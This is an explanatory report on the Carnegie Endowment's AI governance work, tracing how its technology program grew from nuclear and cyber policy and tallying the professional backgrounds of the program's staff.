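# The Carnegie Endowment's work on AI governance

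## What is the Carnegie Endowment, and which parts of it work on AI?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign policy think tank based in Washington, D.C. Andrew Carnegie, the steel manufacturer, founded it in 1910 with a gift of $10 million in bonds. In his deed of gift, he told the trustees to "hasten the abolition of international war" and let them choose the means. Dan Baer, in his essay *Mission over Model* (2026), written while he was interim president, describes it as the oldest think tank on foreign policy and international affairs. Avril Haines, a former US director of national intelligence, has since become president. Carnegie, as it is usually called, is separate from the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the other organizations that Andrew Carnegie founded.

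Carnegie has offices in Washington and California and centers in Beirut, Berlin, Brussels, East Asia and New Delhi, according to its *Who We Are* page. The Beirut center opened in 2006, Brussels in 2007 and New Delhi in 2016. Berlin followed in 2023, the year after the Russian government forced Carnegie to close its Moscow center. The China center began in Beijing and is now registered in Singapore, though Carnegie's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists continuing work with institutions in Beijing and Shanghai. Carnegie says it has over 200 experts, while Baer writes of nearly 300 researchers, and neither explains whom the figure includes.

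Carnegie took in about $49.7 million and spent about $53.7 million in 2025. Its tax filings, listed in ProPublica's *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace* entry, show revenue of $86.8 million for the year to June 2024. But $25.7 million of that came from selling assets, so the difference is poor evidence of a collapse in income. Spending is a steadier guide to Carnegie's size. It rose from $36.5 million in the year to June 2017 to $52.6 million in the year to June 2024, not adjusted for inflation. Carnegie had $569 million in total assets at the end of June 2024.

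### What a foreign policy think tank does

A think tank studies public policy and tries to get its findings to the people who make it. It cannot pass laws or sign treaties, so it can affect policy only by influencing people who can. Baer argues that Carnegie is needed because of a market failure: people in power need certain information to make choices that favor peace, and neither the market nor the bureaucracy will supply it on its own.

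Publishing is the visible part of Carnegie's work. Baer describes its past output as a pyramid, with a small tip of new research, a wider middle layer that synthesizes existing research, and a broad base of commentary and short explainers. He expects the two lower layers to shrink because AI can now write a decent primer on most subjects. The pyramid also helps in judging Carnegie's own publications on AI, which range from short blog posts to papers based on months of fieldwork, so they deserve different weight.

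Carnegie's scholars also brief officials in person. Carnegie says that in 2024 its Middle East specialists briefed scores of diplomats and aid officials on Gaza and Lebanon.

A third activity is convening. In foreign policy this often means Track II dialogues, which are private policy talks between non-officials of different countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. (Track I is diplomacy between governments.) Participants can try out an idea without committing their governments to it. In September 2024 three Carnegie scholars joined a US-China Track II dialogue in Beijing with a security studies center at Tsinghua University. That year Carnegie's Asia scholars also continued back-channel talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the same annual report. Outsiders mostly learn of such meetings from the people who run them, so they have little way to judge what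 the talks achieve.

Carnegie also hires roughly 12 to 15 new graduates each year as James C. Gaither Junior Fellows, who spend a year as full-time research assistants to its senior scholars. They help with data, editing and congressional testimony, and some have worked on technology policy.

### The units that publish on AI

The Washington office has a dozen programs, each focused on a region or a subject, and many of them cover AI. The Technology and International Affairs Program, which Carnegie set up in 2017, has the broadest AI remit. Its authors write about the politics, economics and dangers of AI. The program's page features, for example, *Embodied AI*, a paper by Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi and Scott Singer on China's bet on AI-powered robots.

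The China AI Initiative, a joint project of Carnegie's Asia Program and technology program, studies Chinese AI policy from Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. One of its two directors, Matt Sheehan, is a senior fellow in the Asia Program, and the other, Scott Singer, belongs to the technology program. The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page lists ten team members, seven of whom, including Singer, are in the technology program. The initiative's subjects include frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed technical threshold. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) examined China's AI safety body and how its success or failure might affect discussion of frontier AI risks in China and abroad.

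The Asia Program also publishes on AI outside the initiative. *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026) argues that policymakers in East Asia, where populations are aging and workforces are shrinking, treat AI more as a way to fill jobs than as a threat to them.

The Global Order and Institutions Program looks for new forms of cooperation among states. Its AI work includes *Promise or Peril?*, in which McCauley (2026) studies how AI may change the way leaders think about war, prepare for it and decide to start it.

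The Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program focuses on political power inside countries. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), Steve Feldstein and Shreya Joshi argue that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. They call it a big factor in the rise of the average country's digital repression score from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, though the score also reflects older methods such as internet shutdowns. They add that digital tools help citizens organize and expose corruption, citing the protesters who drove leaders from office in Nepal and Bangladesh.

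Three units outside Washington do their own AI work. Carnegie California is the closest to the industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) announced its launch in Palo Alto in June 2023, and the unit now surveys the state's residents every year on what they expect and fear from AI. An earlier round found that Californians expected AI to have large effects on their work, communities and democracy, and were quite anxious about what those effects would be. The Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie California* page also features the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose more than 20 authors include Singer.

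Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe in Brussels argued in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) that the European Union's turn toward deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and make the bloc lose its credibility in setting norms. Csernatoni also called for more investment and for regulation of dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses.

In the introduction to Carnegie India's collection of essays on the AI summit that India hosted, Nidhi Singh (2026) credited the summit with establishing development, and the spread of AI to people it has yet to reach, as legitimate organizing principles for global cooperation. Singh does not see these as secondary matters for states to take up after they have dealt with safety.

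The Africa Program has also published work on AI (Munga and Quansah 2025), and Jane Munga is also listed among the technology program's staff. The units overlap in people and subjects, so the program named on a publication doesn't reliably show who did the work.

### How the technology program divides its work

AI is one of four areas in the technology program, along with the information environment, cybersecurity and biotechnology. The program uses "information environment" to mean the whole system through which people produce, spread and take in information, and its work there includes ways of countering covert influence campaigns. Its cybersecurity work focuses on risks large enough to spread through whole systems. In biotechnology, it wants faster progress and fewer harmful uses. The Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* page gives three reasons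 for choosing these areas: they are central to world affairs, policy on them is currently open to change, and they lack good independent analysis.

On the program's home page, the Carnegie Endowment divides the AI work into three parts:

| Part of the AI work | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| Geopolitics and international security | Reduce the dangers of a headlong race toward advanced AI |
| International development and economics | Help low- and middle-income economies through the transition to AI |
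| Governance | Build institutions for AI at the international, national and subnational levels |

A paper can easily belong to more than one part. For example, a proposal for an international body to oversee frontier AI would fit under governance because it proposes an institution, but it would also fit under security because that is the institution's purpose.

In a general statement on the Carnegie Endowment's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the program promises to work on both the short term, which it defines as two to five years, and the medium term, which it defines as five to ten. These horizons are ordinary for foreign policy but long for a technology whose leading models change within months. The problem may have changed by the time a proposal has gone through five years of diplomacy.

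The technology program reports to Corey Hinderstein, a vice president who also oversees the Nuclear Policy Program. The nuclear program studies deterrence, the spread of nuclear weapons, and arms control, which means agreements between states that limit weapons or how they are made, deployed or used. These agreements usually depend on verification, which means one party checking that another is complying, for example by sending inspectors to count missiles at a base.

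Both terms recur in Carnegie's writing on AI, and one vice president, Hinderstein, oversees both programs. This shared oversight doesn't establish whether the AI work began as a branch of nuclear arms control or whether arms control veterans carry it out. Hinderstein also oversees the Sustainability, Climate, and Geopolitics Program, which doesn't imply that Carnegie's climate research grew out of its nuclear research.

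### Why "Carnegie says" is usually the wrong phrase

Carnegie has a rule that its authors speak for themselves. The notice under its articles reads, in part, "Carnegie does not take institutional positions on public policy issues". According to the notice, the views are the author's own, and Carnegie, its staff and its trustees may not share them. Even Baer's essay on Carnegie's future carries the notice, although he was running Carnegie when he wrote it.

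Journalists often drop the distinction. On June 23, 2026, Carnegie fellow Raluca Csernatoni argued in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech* (2026) that the EU was paying for drones, military AI and other new technology without a clear account of the wars it was preparing for. Her commentary appeared on Carnegie Europe's blog with the usual notice beneath it. Eight days later, bne IntelliNews published *Europe's defence tech push risks outpacing strategy, Carnegie warns* (2026). The article named Csernatoni and quoted her at length, but it also called the blog post a "report" and wrote that "Carnegie" argued Europe's flagship defense projects were fragmented and declined to advocate technological self-sufficiency.

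All of this made Csernatoni's argument seem to have more people behind it than it did, though it didn't misstate the argument by much. A reader of the headline would think that a large institution had studied the matter and reached a conclusion, when one specialist had made an argument that colleagues were free to reject.

The same mistake does more harm when it combines several authors' views. Singh wants development to rank beside safety in global talks on AI, while the geopolitics part of the technology program aims to reduce the dangers of an AI race. A government could reasonably pursue both goals at once. Carnegie has no institutional view on which should come first, so it is inaccurate to quote either as the institution's opinion.

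Some authors have only a loose tie to the Carnegie Endowment. Visiting scholars publish under Carnegie's name for a limited period, and nonresident scholars do so while holding a main job elsewhere. Zilan Qian, a nonresident scholar on Carnegie's China AI team, is also a research scholar at GovAI, a separate organization that studies AI governance.

The rule covers only answers to policy questions, so an institution can still lean one way through the questions it pays people to study. The aim on Carnegie's *AI x Geopolitics and International Security* page, "Reducing dangers of the break-neck race toward advanced AI", assumes that a race is under way and that it is dangerous. An analyst who thought the United States should simply speed up would have worded it differently. Carnegie also decides whom to hire and, with its donors, which projects go ahead.

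Carnegie as an institution opened an office in Palo Alto, spent $53.7 million, and set up a program on technology, but a proposal for how governments should handle AI represents the views of the people who signed it.

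## How did a nuclear and cyber policy institution come to study AI?

Carnegie's technology program grew out of a project on cyber conflict that two nuclear policy specialists, George Perkovich and Ariel (Eli) Levite, were running by 2015. Carnegie included AI among the program's subjects when it set up the program in 2017, but AI became the main subject only several years later.

### A code of conduct for reactor exporters

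Perkovich was a vice president for studies from 2003 through 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *George Perkovich* page, and works mainly on nuclear deterrence, nonproliferation and disarmament. Levite came to Carnegie in 2008, after five years as a senior official at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission.

In October 2008 the nuclear program brought together the companies that sell nuclear power plants abroad and a panel of outside experts. It wanted the companies to agree on common export standards. Perkovich and Radzinsky wrote in *A common high standard for nuclear power plant exports* that export laws differed from country to country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their export controls, helped keep weapons-usable technology from being sold abroad, but no single agreement dealt with all the risks of exporting civilian power plants.

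The companies and experts spent three years drafting the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct. The six principles cover safety, security, environmental protection and spent fuel, compensation for nuclear damage, nonproliferation, and ethics. Nine companies from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States adopted them in September 2011, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011). World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* described the nine as all the current reactor exporters, though no Chinese company was among them.

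The code was voluntary and not legally binding. Each company separately agreed to apply it when negotiating contracts, designing plants and dealing with customer states. Much of the text restated existing rules. In the preamble to the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), for example, the companies committed to export strictly in line with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Because they were competitors, lawyers monitored the talks to keep them from sharing commercially sensitive information. The companies also agreed to meet periodically to review their progress and update the text.

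The 2011 announcement mentioned no inspections or penalties, so the code relied mostly on the companies' concern for their reputations. Carnegie compared it with codes in the oil, clothing and drug industries, where companies had decided that a reputation for responsible behavior was good for business.

Carnegie convened the companies, guided the drafting and ran the later review meetings, with help from the law firm Foley Hoag. The list of adopters had grown to twelve by 2016, when Carnegie suspended the project. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* page gives no reason for the suspension. The code is good evidence that Carnegie could get competitors from six countries to agree on a text, but much weaker evidence that the text changed how they sold reactors.

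### From nuclear policy to cyber policy

Perkovich and Levite were already discussing cyber conflict with officials by early 2014. On October 7, 2015, Carnegie announced that it had hired Tim Maurer from New America, another Washington think tank, to help lead a new cyber policy project. He would work with Perkovich and Levite, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Appoints Expert for New Cyberpolicy Initiative* (2015). The best estimate is therefore that the Cyber Policy Initiative began in 2015, and Perkovich and Levite were probably its founders. Its first goal was to develop norms, or shared expectations of conduct, for offensive cyber operations.

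In a 2018 interview, Cis Magazine's *Adopting Nuclear Experiences to the Cyber World*, Levite said Carnegie took up cyber issues because its staff came to think they could use the same skills there as in their nuclear work. They had spent years trying to develop global rules for nuclear technology as well as analyzing it. His examples of the nuclear work were the exporters' principles and the Nuclear Firewall, a six-year effort to draw a clearer line between peaceful nuclear programs and weapons programs.

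This is the most direct evidence that the technology work grew out of the nuclear work. It is one participant's account, given a few years later, but other documents support it. For instance, Hoffman and Levite held posts in both the nuclear program and the Cyber Policy Initiative when they wrote a 2017 report on how companies defend themselves against hackers.

Levite did not think nuclear arms control would work for cyber weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and promise eventual disarmament, while the other members give them up and get access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they use it only for those purposes. Levite doubted that many countries would accept such an unequal bargain over cyber weapons, that important states would give those weapons up,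 or that anyone could verify cyber technology the way inspectors verify nuclear technology.

Levite thought the IAEA had another drawback as a model because its members are governments, while some of the most important players in cyberspace are companies. He preferred the example of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names and includes companies and other groups alongside governments.

### What carried over from the nuclear work

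The practice of getting governments and companies to agree on voluntary rules did carry over. A Carnegie Endowment brief on cyber defense proposed guiding principles, perhaps in a voluntary code of conduct, for measures companies were taking against attackers inside and outside their own networks. It ruled out "hacking back". The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave the Cyber Policy Initiative $2 million over two years. MeriTalk reported that the initiative was focusing on market forces that could push technology suppliers and users toward better security.

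Levite (2019) took the idea further in *ICT Supply Chain Integrity*, which dealt with governments and companies that secretly weaken technology products, for example by building in hidden access. Levite proposed that governments give up systemic tampering, meaning tampering that affects products in general use, and that companies refuse to help any government do it. Companies would also fix known flaws quickly and let customers turn off remote access.

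Levite suggested six ways to get governments and companies to keep these promises, from trade agreements to pressure from insurers. One was a corporate responsibility process in which companies would accept audits and hear complaints. In an endnote, Levite listed the reactor exporters' principles, "now suspended", among five inspiring precedents. So at least one Carnegie scholar has cited the principles as a model for technology companies, though only in passing. Levite was writing about makers of computers, network equipment and industrial control systems, not AI developers.

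The paper also shows that Levite still had an arms controller's concern with verification. Levite warned that norms without verification could be worse than useless, and recommended that companies record the origin of every component so that investigators could trace a suspicious flaw to its source. An independent body would examine serious flaws. Levite accepted that some tampering would still escape detection, but wanted to ensure that no one could count on going undetected.

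Levite has since returned to nuclear energy with a similar approach. In *Promoting Responsible Nuclear Energy Conduct*, Levite and Dalton (2026) proposed nine principles, this time addressed mainly to states. They thought governments might accept a short package more easily than each principle by itself.

### The book of analogies

The Cyber Policy Initiative's best-known early product was *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), a book of essays that compare cyber conflict with older kinds of conflict. In the introduction, Perkovich and Levite say that officials in seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China, kept using historical analogies to make sense of cyber weapons, sometimes badly. They took four of the essays from an earlier American collection and commissioned ten more.

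The book covers nuclear weapons less than its editors' backgrounds might suggest. Only two of the fourteen essays have "nuclear" in their titles. One compares how governments adapted to nuclear and cyber technology, and the other is about when leaders should let subordinates act without new orders. The rest draw on subjects such as drones, economic warfare, the railways of 1914, air defense and privateering. James Acton, codirector of Carnegie's nuclear program, wrote about precision-guided weapons. Perkovich and Levite warned readers to be especially careful in judging which features of the nuclear era carry over to the cyber era.

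They found large differences. Perkovich and Levite noted in *Conclusions* that cyber weapons are cheap compared with nuclear and advanced conventional weapons, so many more states and groups can get them. Governments can develop and use them in secret, and victims often struggle to work out who attacked them. The same software can also be used both to spy and to prepare an attack. If one nuclear-armed state found another's software in its missile warning system during a crisis, it might mistake spying for the first step of an attack and feel pressure to use its own forces before it lost them.

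Perkovich and Levite chose not to make policy recommendations to governments because they thought cyber technology was changing too fast for advice not tied to a particular situation. Writers of policy papers on AI face the same difficulty.

### The technology program and its directors

On March 27, 2017, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) announced the Technology and International Affairs Program. Perkovich would lead the program, which would build on the Cyber Policy Initiative to cover cybersecurity, AI, biotechnology and other subjects. Denis McDonough, White House chief of staff until that January, joined as a senior fellow. The program's stated purpose was to narrow the gap between the pace of innovation and the rules governing it.

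Perkovich now oversaw both the technology and nuclear programs. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *George Perkovich* entry also lists the South Asia Program among those he oversaw, and includes among his interests new ways for governments and companies to jointly manage strategic technologies. That description fits both the exporters' principles and the cyber work.

In July 2017 Katherine Charlet became the program's first director. She had been acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy and had spent a decade at the Defense Department and the White House. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017), Charlet and Perkovich would continue the Cyber Policy Initiative, which Levite and Maurer co-directed at the time, and launch initiatives on AI and biotechnology.

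Marjory Blumenthal directed the program from 2021 to 2022, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Marjory Blumenthal* entry. Blumenthal had spent much of a long career on computing and science policy, including as executive director of the president's council of science advisers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Marjory S Blumenthal* page lists five items from this period, including articles on China's strategy for technical standards and the cybersecurity of self-driving vehicles, and an event on computer chips. Blumenthal also reviewed drafts for a Carnegie project on cloud computing, whose authors came from the nuclear program, the Cyber Policy Initiative and the technology program.

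Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson now co-direct the program. Bateman connects it to the cyber work and is acknowledged in Levite's 2019 paper as a colleague from the Cyber Policy Initiative. Bateman's Carnegie Endowment page lists cyber operations, disinformation, AI and techno-nationalism (the use of technology policy to serve national power) as research areas. Bateman also wrote a book-length study in 2022 of how far the United States should separate its technology sector from China's.

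Perkovich's term as vice president ended in 2024, and he remains at Carnegie as a senior fellow in the nuclear program. Corey Hinderstein, who had run nuclear nonproliferation work in the US government until January 2025, took over both programs in February 2025. Export Compliance Daily covered the appointment in *Former US Nuclear Arms Control Official Joins Carnegie*. A vice president from the nuclear field had overseen the technology program since it began, so her appointment continued that arrangement.

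### When AI became the main subject

Carnegie authors were writing about AI by January 2018, but some of the early pieces came from outside the technology program. In *A Good Year for Artificial Intelligence*, Reddy (2018), writing from Carnegie India, argued that people should discuss AI as a tool for humans more than as a replacement for them. Feldstein, who worked in the democracy program, published a question-and-answer piece on AI in January 2019 that Carnegie also filed under the technology program. Brattberg, the director of Carnegie's Europe Program, was the first author of a later paper on Europe's AI strategy, written with Csernatoni and Rugova.

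Meanwhile, cyber policy still dominated the technology program. A 2019 working paper by Kavanagh on how to govern new technologies covered AI as one of four technologies. In Levite's paper of the same year, the program thanked its donors for supporting its "work on cyber policy". This wording is weak evidence by itself, since a cyber paper would naturally thank cyber donors, but it is consistent with the program's other output. The Carnegie Endowment's general statement on AI also explains the technology largely through the program's other subjects, such as how AI could improve or harm cyber stability, or steer biotechnology toward discoveries or abuses.

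The program now lists AI first among its four subjects. The Carnegie Endowment's staff page mentions AI in the short work descriptions of four researchers based at the program: Anton Leicht, Scott Singer, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy. The same page describes none of the program's resident staff as specializing in cybersecurity, although Bateman still works on cyber operations. Cyber work continues on a smaller scale, with projects on norms, encryption, the financial system and the war in Ukraine, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Cyber and Digital Policy* page.

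Carnegie doesn't seem to have announced its move into AI, so the date has to be estimated. Blumenthal's list of publications suggests that it hadn't happened by early 2022. By 2025 Singer and others were publishing on frontier AI risks and China's AI safety body. The move most likely happened in 2023 or 2024, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and governments became much more interested in AI. By then Carnegie also had a president with a background in technology law. In September 2021 it had chosen Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a California Supreme Court justice whose cases had included privacy and technology.

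### Nuclear policy, cyber policy or China studies?

Cyber policy is the most likely origin of the technology program. Carnegie said in 2017 that it was building the program on the Cyber Policy Initiative, and it chose a cyber official as the first director. One of the two current directors worked on the initiative.

Nuclear policy contributed indirectly to the AI work. Nuclear specialists started the cyber work, and one of them, Perkovich, oversaw the technology program until 2024. They also brought their experience of negotiating voluntary rules with companies. The exporters' principles were an industry code with no treaty behind them, and Levite had rejected traditional arms control as a model for cyberspace by early 2018, before AI was a large part of the program. It is therefore misleading to say that the AI work grew out of nuclear arms control. Levite's judgment was about cyber weapons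 and does not settle whether arms control could work for AI.

The work on China has a partly separate origin. The technology program shares the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative with the Asia Program, and the research requires skills that no one would have learned from working on the reactor code or the Cyber Policy Initiative. But the technology program already had its own interest in China before AI became its main focus, as Blumenthal's article on standards and Bateman's study of the US-China technology split show.

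## Are the staff arms control veterans, technologists or something else?

Most of the staff are neither arms control veterans nor technologists. In early September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment listed 22 current members of its technology program. Only one, Corey Hinderstein, had clearly made a career in nuclear security and arms control, and none was clearly an engineer or a computer scientist. Most of the others whose careers are known came from social science, government or business.

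### Counting the roster

The roster lists 27 people, five of whom have left. Of the remaining 22, eight are nonresident scholars and three are visitors, so half have either a temporary post or a main job elsewhere. Hinderstein divides her time among three programs, and Jane Munga belongs to the Africa Program. That leaves at most nine people whose main post is in the technology program.

The table lists each person once, under the field they mostly worked in before Carnegie. People who joined soon after their studies appear under the subject they studied, and nonresident scholars under their main job elsewhere.

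| Main background | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Social science, philosophy or policy research | Seth Lazar, Arthur Nelson, Teddy Tawil, Alicia Wanless, Sam Winter-Levy | 5 |
| Government or politics, outside the nuclear field | Jon Bateman, Anton Leicht, Alejandro Mayorkas | 3 |
| Business | Edna Conway, Shikoh Gitau, Bob Kolasky | 3 |
| China studies | Scott Singer | 1 |
| Law | Jonathan Zittrain | 1 |
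| Natural science | Lucas Fluegel | 1 |
| Nuclear policy or arms control | Corey Hinderstein | 1 |
| Engineering or computer science | None | 0 |
| Earlier career not given on the roster | Thom Crockett, Nikita Lalwani, Jane Munga, Teddy Nemeroff, Lakshmee Sharma, Govind Shivkumar, Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi | 7 |

Several people could go under another heading. Bateman has a law degree, but his earlier jobs were in defense and intelligence. Singer's doctorate is in international relations, but he specializes in China and speaks Mandarin. Wanless is under social science because of a book on how people compete over information. Tawil studied ethics, politics and economics, but has worked at Sana, a company that sells AI to businesses, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Teddy Tawil* page.

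The roster lists no earlier career for seven of the 22 people. Even if all seven were arms control veterans, which is very unlikely, they and Hinderstein would make up only eight of the 22, so the program can't consist mainly of arms control veterans. But several of the seven could be technologists, so the table's count of zero technologists is a minimum.

The program's four resident AI researchers are Leicht, Singer, Tawil and Winter-Levy. None of them came from nuclear policy, and their Carnegie biographies mention no work on building or testing frontier models.

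The roster also leaves out people in other programs who write about AI, such as Matt Sheehan of the Asia Program, who co-directs the China AI Initiative. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) uses Chinese media reports and conversations with people in China's AI policy community to study reactions to American proposals for a slowdown. Counting Sheehan would enlarge the China group.

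### Two careers in arms control

Hinderstein's career has focused on the spread of nuclear weapons and on ways to check that states keep their promises. She was deputy director of the Institute for Science and International Security, and in 2006 she joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In 2010 she edited a book on monitoring, verification and enforcement in a world without nuclear weapons.

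Corey Hinderstein moved into government in February 2015, joining the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear weapons and works to stop their spread. According to her Department of Energy page, she led the department's preparations for the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit and also worked on Iran's nuclear program. She returned to the Nuclear Threat Initiative as a vice president, and in November 2021 the Senate confirmed her as head of the NNSA's nonproliferation work. For part of 2024 she was also the agency's acting second-in-command.

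Carnegie hired Corey Hinderstein as a manager, and her own research is still mostly on nuclear issues. Her Carnegie page lists her main subjects as nuclear strategy, security and nonproliferation, followed by new technologies of strategic importance. She can shape the AI work by choosing people and approving projects, but others write most of it.

Ariel Levite is the other clear arms control veteran. He isn't on the roster, although the program's cyber policy page still lists him as a senior fellow in both the nuclear and technology programs. Counting him would make two out of 23.

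Levite began as a scholar of Israeli security at Tel Aviv University. He later ran the Israeli defense ministry's arms control bureau and served as deputy national security adviser for defense policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Ariel (Eli) Levite* page. In 2000 he took a two-year leave from the civil service to help lead a Stanford project on the discriminate use of force, then moved to the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. Nearly all the publications on his Carnegie page are about nuclear weapons, missile defense or Israeli strategy.

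Levite's present work is partly about technology. The Belfer Center's *Ariel E. Levite* page says he studies nuclear energy and how societies can withstand the risks of becoming more digital. AI could fall under the second subject, but neither page mentions it. In 2026, CTech, an Israeli technology news site, interviewed him about whether Iran would seek nuclear weapons.

### Who counts as a technologist?

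If a technologist is someone who has designed or studied computer systems, Gitau is the most likely person on the roster to qualify. She runs Qhala, an African digital innovation company, and has more than ten years' experience in digital technology. Zittrain is best known as a scholar of internet law, but he is also a professor of computer science at Harvard.

A looser definition would include people who have worked in or advised technology businesses. Tawil would qualify through his job at Sana, and Conway through her advice to companies and governments on technology, security and supply chains. That would bring the total to four of the 15 people whose backgrounds are known, and three of the four are nonresident scholars.

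Fluegel has the clearest scientific training among the residents and visitors, though it is in biology. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Lucas Fluegel* page, he has a doctorate in biochemistry from Scripps Research, where he engineered bacteria and helped build a public collection of useful strains. His work at Carnegie is also on biotechnology. Crockett's title, "AI Strategy and Execution Manager", suggests a job helping Carnegie use AI more than studying it.

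The program has hired from the technology industry before. Michael Nelson, an earlier director, had worked at IBM, Microsoft and Cloudflare, although his jobs at Microsoft and Cloudflare were in public policy.

### From the Pentagon, Oxford and Princeton

Bateman, a director of the program, came to it from national security. He was a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, a director for cyber strategy in the office of the secretary of defense, and a speechwriter and adviser to General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior US military officer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he also has a law degree from Harvard, hosts its main podcast and teaches at Georgetown University.

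His co-director, Arthur Nelson, studied political science in Toronto, worked on election security for the agency that runs Ontario's elections, and then did research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. At Carnegie, he co-wrote a 2020 strategy for protecting the financial system against cyberattacks and took part in Track II dialogues with Germany, Australia, China and India, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Arthur Nelson* page. He was still the program's deputy director when the Aspen Security Forum published its *Arthur Nelson* page.

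Singer combined China studies with work on AI policy. He worked for the State Department and the US Senate before co-founding the Oxford China Policy Lab, a group that researches ways to reduce risks in US-China relations, according to DigiChina's *Scott Singer* page. He then completed a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. He also studied Chinese in Taipei.

Scott Singer has influenced AI policy partly through reports written with technical experts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer* page names him as lead writer of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report, which informed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Singer was also a writer on the second *International AI Safety Report*, which was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and summarizes the evidence on AI risks. This work required him to understand technical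 findings and explain them in terms officials could use. He wasn't hired to produce the findings, and the work doesn't show that he could have.

Winter-Levy's background is in journalism and political science. He studied English literature at Oxford, edited at *Foreign Affairs* and reported for *The Economist*. His Princeton doctorate was about the strategic costs and benefits of proxy warfare, in which a state fights through someone else's forces, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Sam Winter-Levy* page. Before he joined Carnegie, he was a doctoral candidate with a fellowship from the US Institute of Peace, according to the *Sam Winter-Levy* page of ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Carnegie promoted him to senior fellow between June and early September 2026.

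He had studied how states weigh the risks of conflict, a subject with little connection to computing, and at Carnegie he applies that training to AI.

### How people join, and what the jobs pay

In early January 2025, Carnegie advertised a research post in the program for a fellow or senior fellow, with a salary of $110,000 to $205,000 a year depending on experience, education and rank. In the advertisement, *Research Scholar, Technology and International Affairs* (2025), Carnegie particularly invited applications from people who worked on AI policy, including AI governance, geopolitics and AI in poorer countries.

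Applicants needed an advanced degree, in any subject. Carnegie wanted people who could find a policy problem that was both important and solvable, propose a practical remedy, write well and build coalitions. It preferred candidates with an outstanding record in technology policy and would hire them from government, research, universities or companies. Engineering skill alone would not have been enough, so Carnegie's hiring criteria at least partly explain why the roster has few technologists.

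Before joining Carnegie, Anton Leicht was a policy adviser in the German parliament and did political analysis and lobbying at a Berlin consultancy, by his own account. He has submitted a doctoral dissertation on democratic oversight of AI agents. He was a visiting scholar in March 2026, according to an earlier version of his Carnegie page, and a fellow by June. The visiting post gave him and Carnegie a chance to try each other out before the fellowship, although Carnegie has not said that this was the plan.

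Kolasky holds a nonresident post at Carnegie alongside his job as a senior vice president at Exiger, where he works on the risks that suppliers pose to companies. Such posts give Carnegie some expertise that it might struggle to afford full-time, but they don't guarantee that the people who hold them will spend much time on its work.

The Gaither fellowship is the most junior entry position, and the roster lists Noah Tan as a former Gaither fellow in the program. Research analysts rank above the fellows, and Sharma and Zvenyhorodskyi are now senior research analysts. Analysts can publish under their own names as well as help other scholars. Zvenyhorodskyi, for example, co-wrote the paper on Chinese robots with Singer.

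### Where former AI fellows go

Alasdair Phillips-Robins is the only former AI fellow on the roster. He studied history at Cambridge and law at Yale, worked at *Foreign Affairs*, and clerked for a federal appeals judge. From 2023 to 2025 he advised Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, on AI, computer chips and export controls. He then studied technology and national security at Carnegie.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins was still a fellow in June 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but had left by early September. His Carnegie page lists no later employer. Holden Karnofsky, an earlier visiting scholar who wrote about AI, went on to work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two departures are too few to show whether Carnegie fellows usually move on to government, industry or research.

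The program lost a rare kind of experience when Phillips-Robins left. He had advised the secretary in charge of US chip export controls while the government was tightening them. Someone with that history knows which proposals an agency can carry out and which ones its lawyers will reject. Carnegie has so few resident AI researchers that it can lose much of its practical knowledge of a subject when one person leaves.

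### What the mix is good for, and what it lacks

Carnegie's staff are well equipped to study what governments want and how they make decisions. Baer writes that most of his colleagues trained as social scientists, political scientists or political theorists. He compares them to anthropologists who study policymakers. Many of the staff do their research through fieldwork, including interviews with officials who would not put their views in writing.

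This suits many of the questions the program studies. A researcher who wants to know whether Beijing would join a safety agreement needs Chinese and good contacts more than the ability to train a model. Leicht's experience in lobbying and parliamentary work is just as useful for judging whether European politicians would pay for a national AI program.

The staff are weaker in quantitative work. Baer writes that Carnegie has often depended on outside economists, pollsters and statistical agencies for its data, and sometimes for the analysis. He was describing the whole institution, so the technology program may be better or worse than average.

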